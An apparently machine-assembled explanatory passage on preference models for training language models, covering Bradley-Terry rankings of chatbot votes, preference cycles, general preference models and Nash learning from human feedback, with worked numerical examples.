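The effect can't create a cycle, since multiplying a gap by 1.37 never changes which model is ahead, but it does break the rule that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. The leaderboard hardly changes when Bakshi and colleagues correct for it, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one, though the developer could measure that from direct votes between the two, without a statistical model.

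### Fitting a scale to a cycle

If the data do contain a cycle, a Bradley-Terry model still returns a ranking. Suppose a population compares three responses equally often, with these results:

| Comparison | Actual win rate | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80% | 63% |
| B against C | 60% | 43% |
| C against A | 60% | 43% |

When every pair is compared the same number of times, the fitted model ranks responses by their total wins. A has the most because of its large lead over B, and C comes second. The resulting order of A, C, B reverses two of the three majority preferences. A language model trained to earn the highest reward would produce A, although 60% of people prefer C to A.

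The ranking can also depend on which pairs people happen to compare. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 67% of the time. If people compare every pair equally often, the model ranks all three as tied. If they compare A with B ten times as often as they compare either with C, the model puts A first and B last, although nobody's preferences have changed.

*General preference models* can represent cycles by giving each item more than one number. In a simple version, A has a quality s and two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, while B has a quality t and coordinates y₁ and y₂. The log-odds that A beats B are

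(s − t) + (x₁y₂ − x₂y₁)

Swapping the two items reverses the sign, so the two win probabilities still add up to 100%. If three items have equal quality and are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 0.89, each beats the next 67% of the time.

The extra numbers take data to estimate, and they are useful only if the cycles are stable. Bakshi and colleagues tried a general preference model with four extra parameters for each chatbot. It predicted new Arena votes almost no better than Bradley-Terry, and it did worse on pairs of chatbots that weren't compared in its training data. So there is little sign of stable cycles in the chatbots' overall results. Cycles among responses to particular prompts could still exist and average out across prompts.

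Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the reward model's scores. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a neural network learns to estimate how likely people are to prefer one response to another. Two language models then play a game in which each is trained to produce responses that people would prefer to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing its strategy.

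For the three responses above, the equilibrium is to give C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each. Any of the three wins exactly half the time against this mixture. Always giving A would be worse, since an opponent could answer with C and win 60% of the time.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single response if that response beats every other by a majority, and a mixture if no such response exists. They see the mixture as a way to preserve minority preferences, which would be lost by fully optimizing a reward model. Their analysis assumes almost no penalty for moving away from the original language model. In practice both methods include such a penalty, which also helps RLHF keep some variety. The mixture is also random, so if A, B and C appeal to different groups of users, those who prefer B would get it only one time in five.
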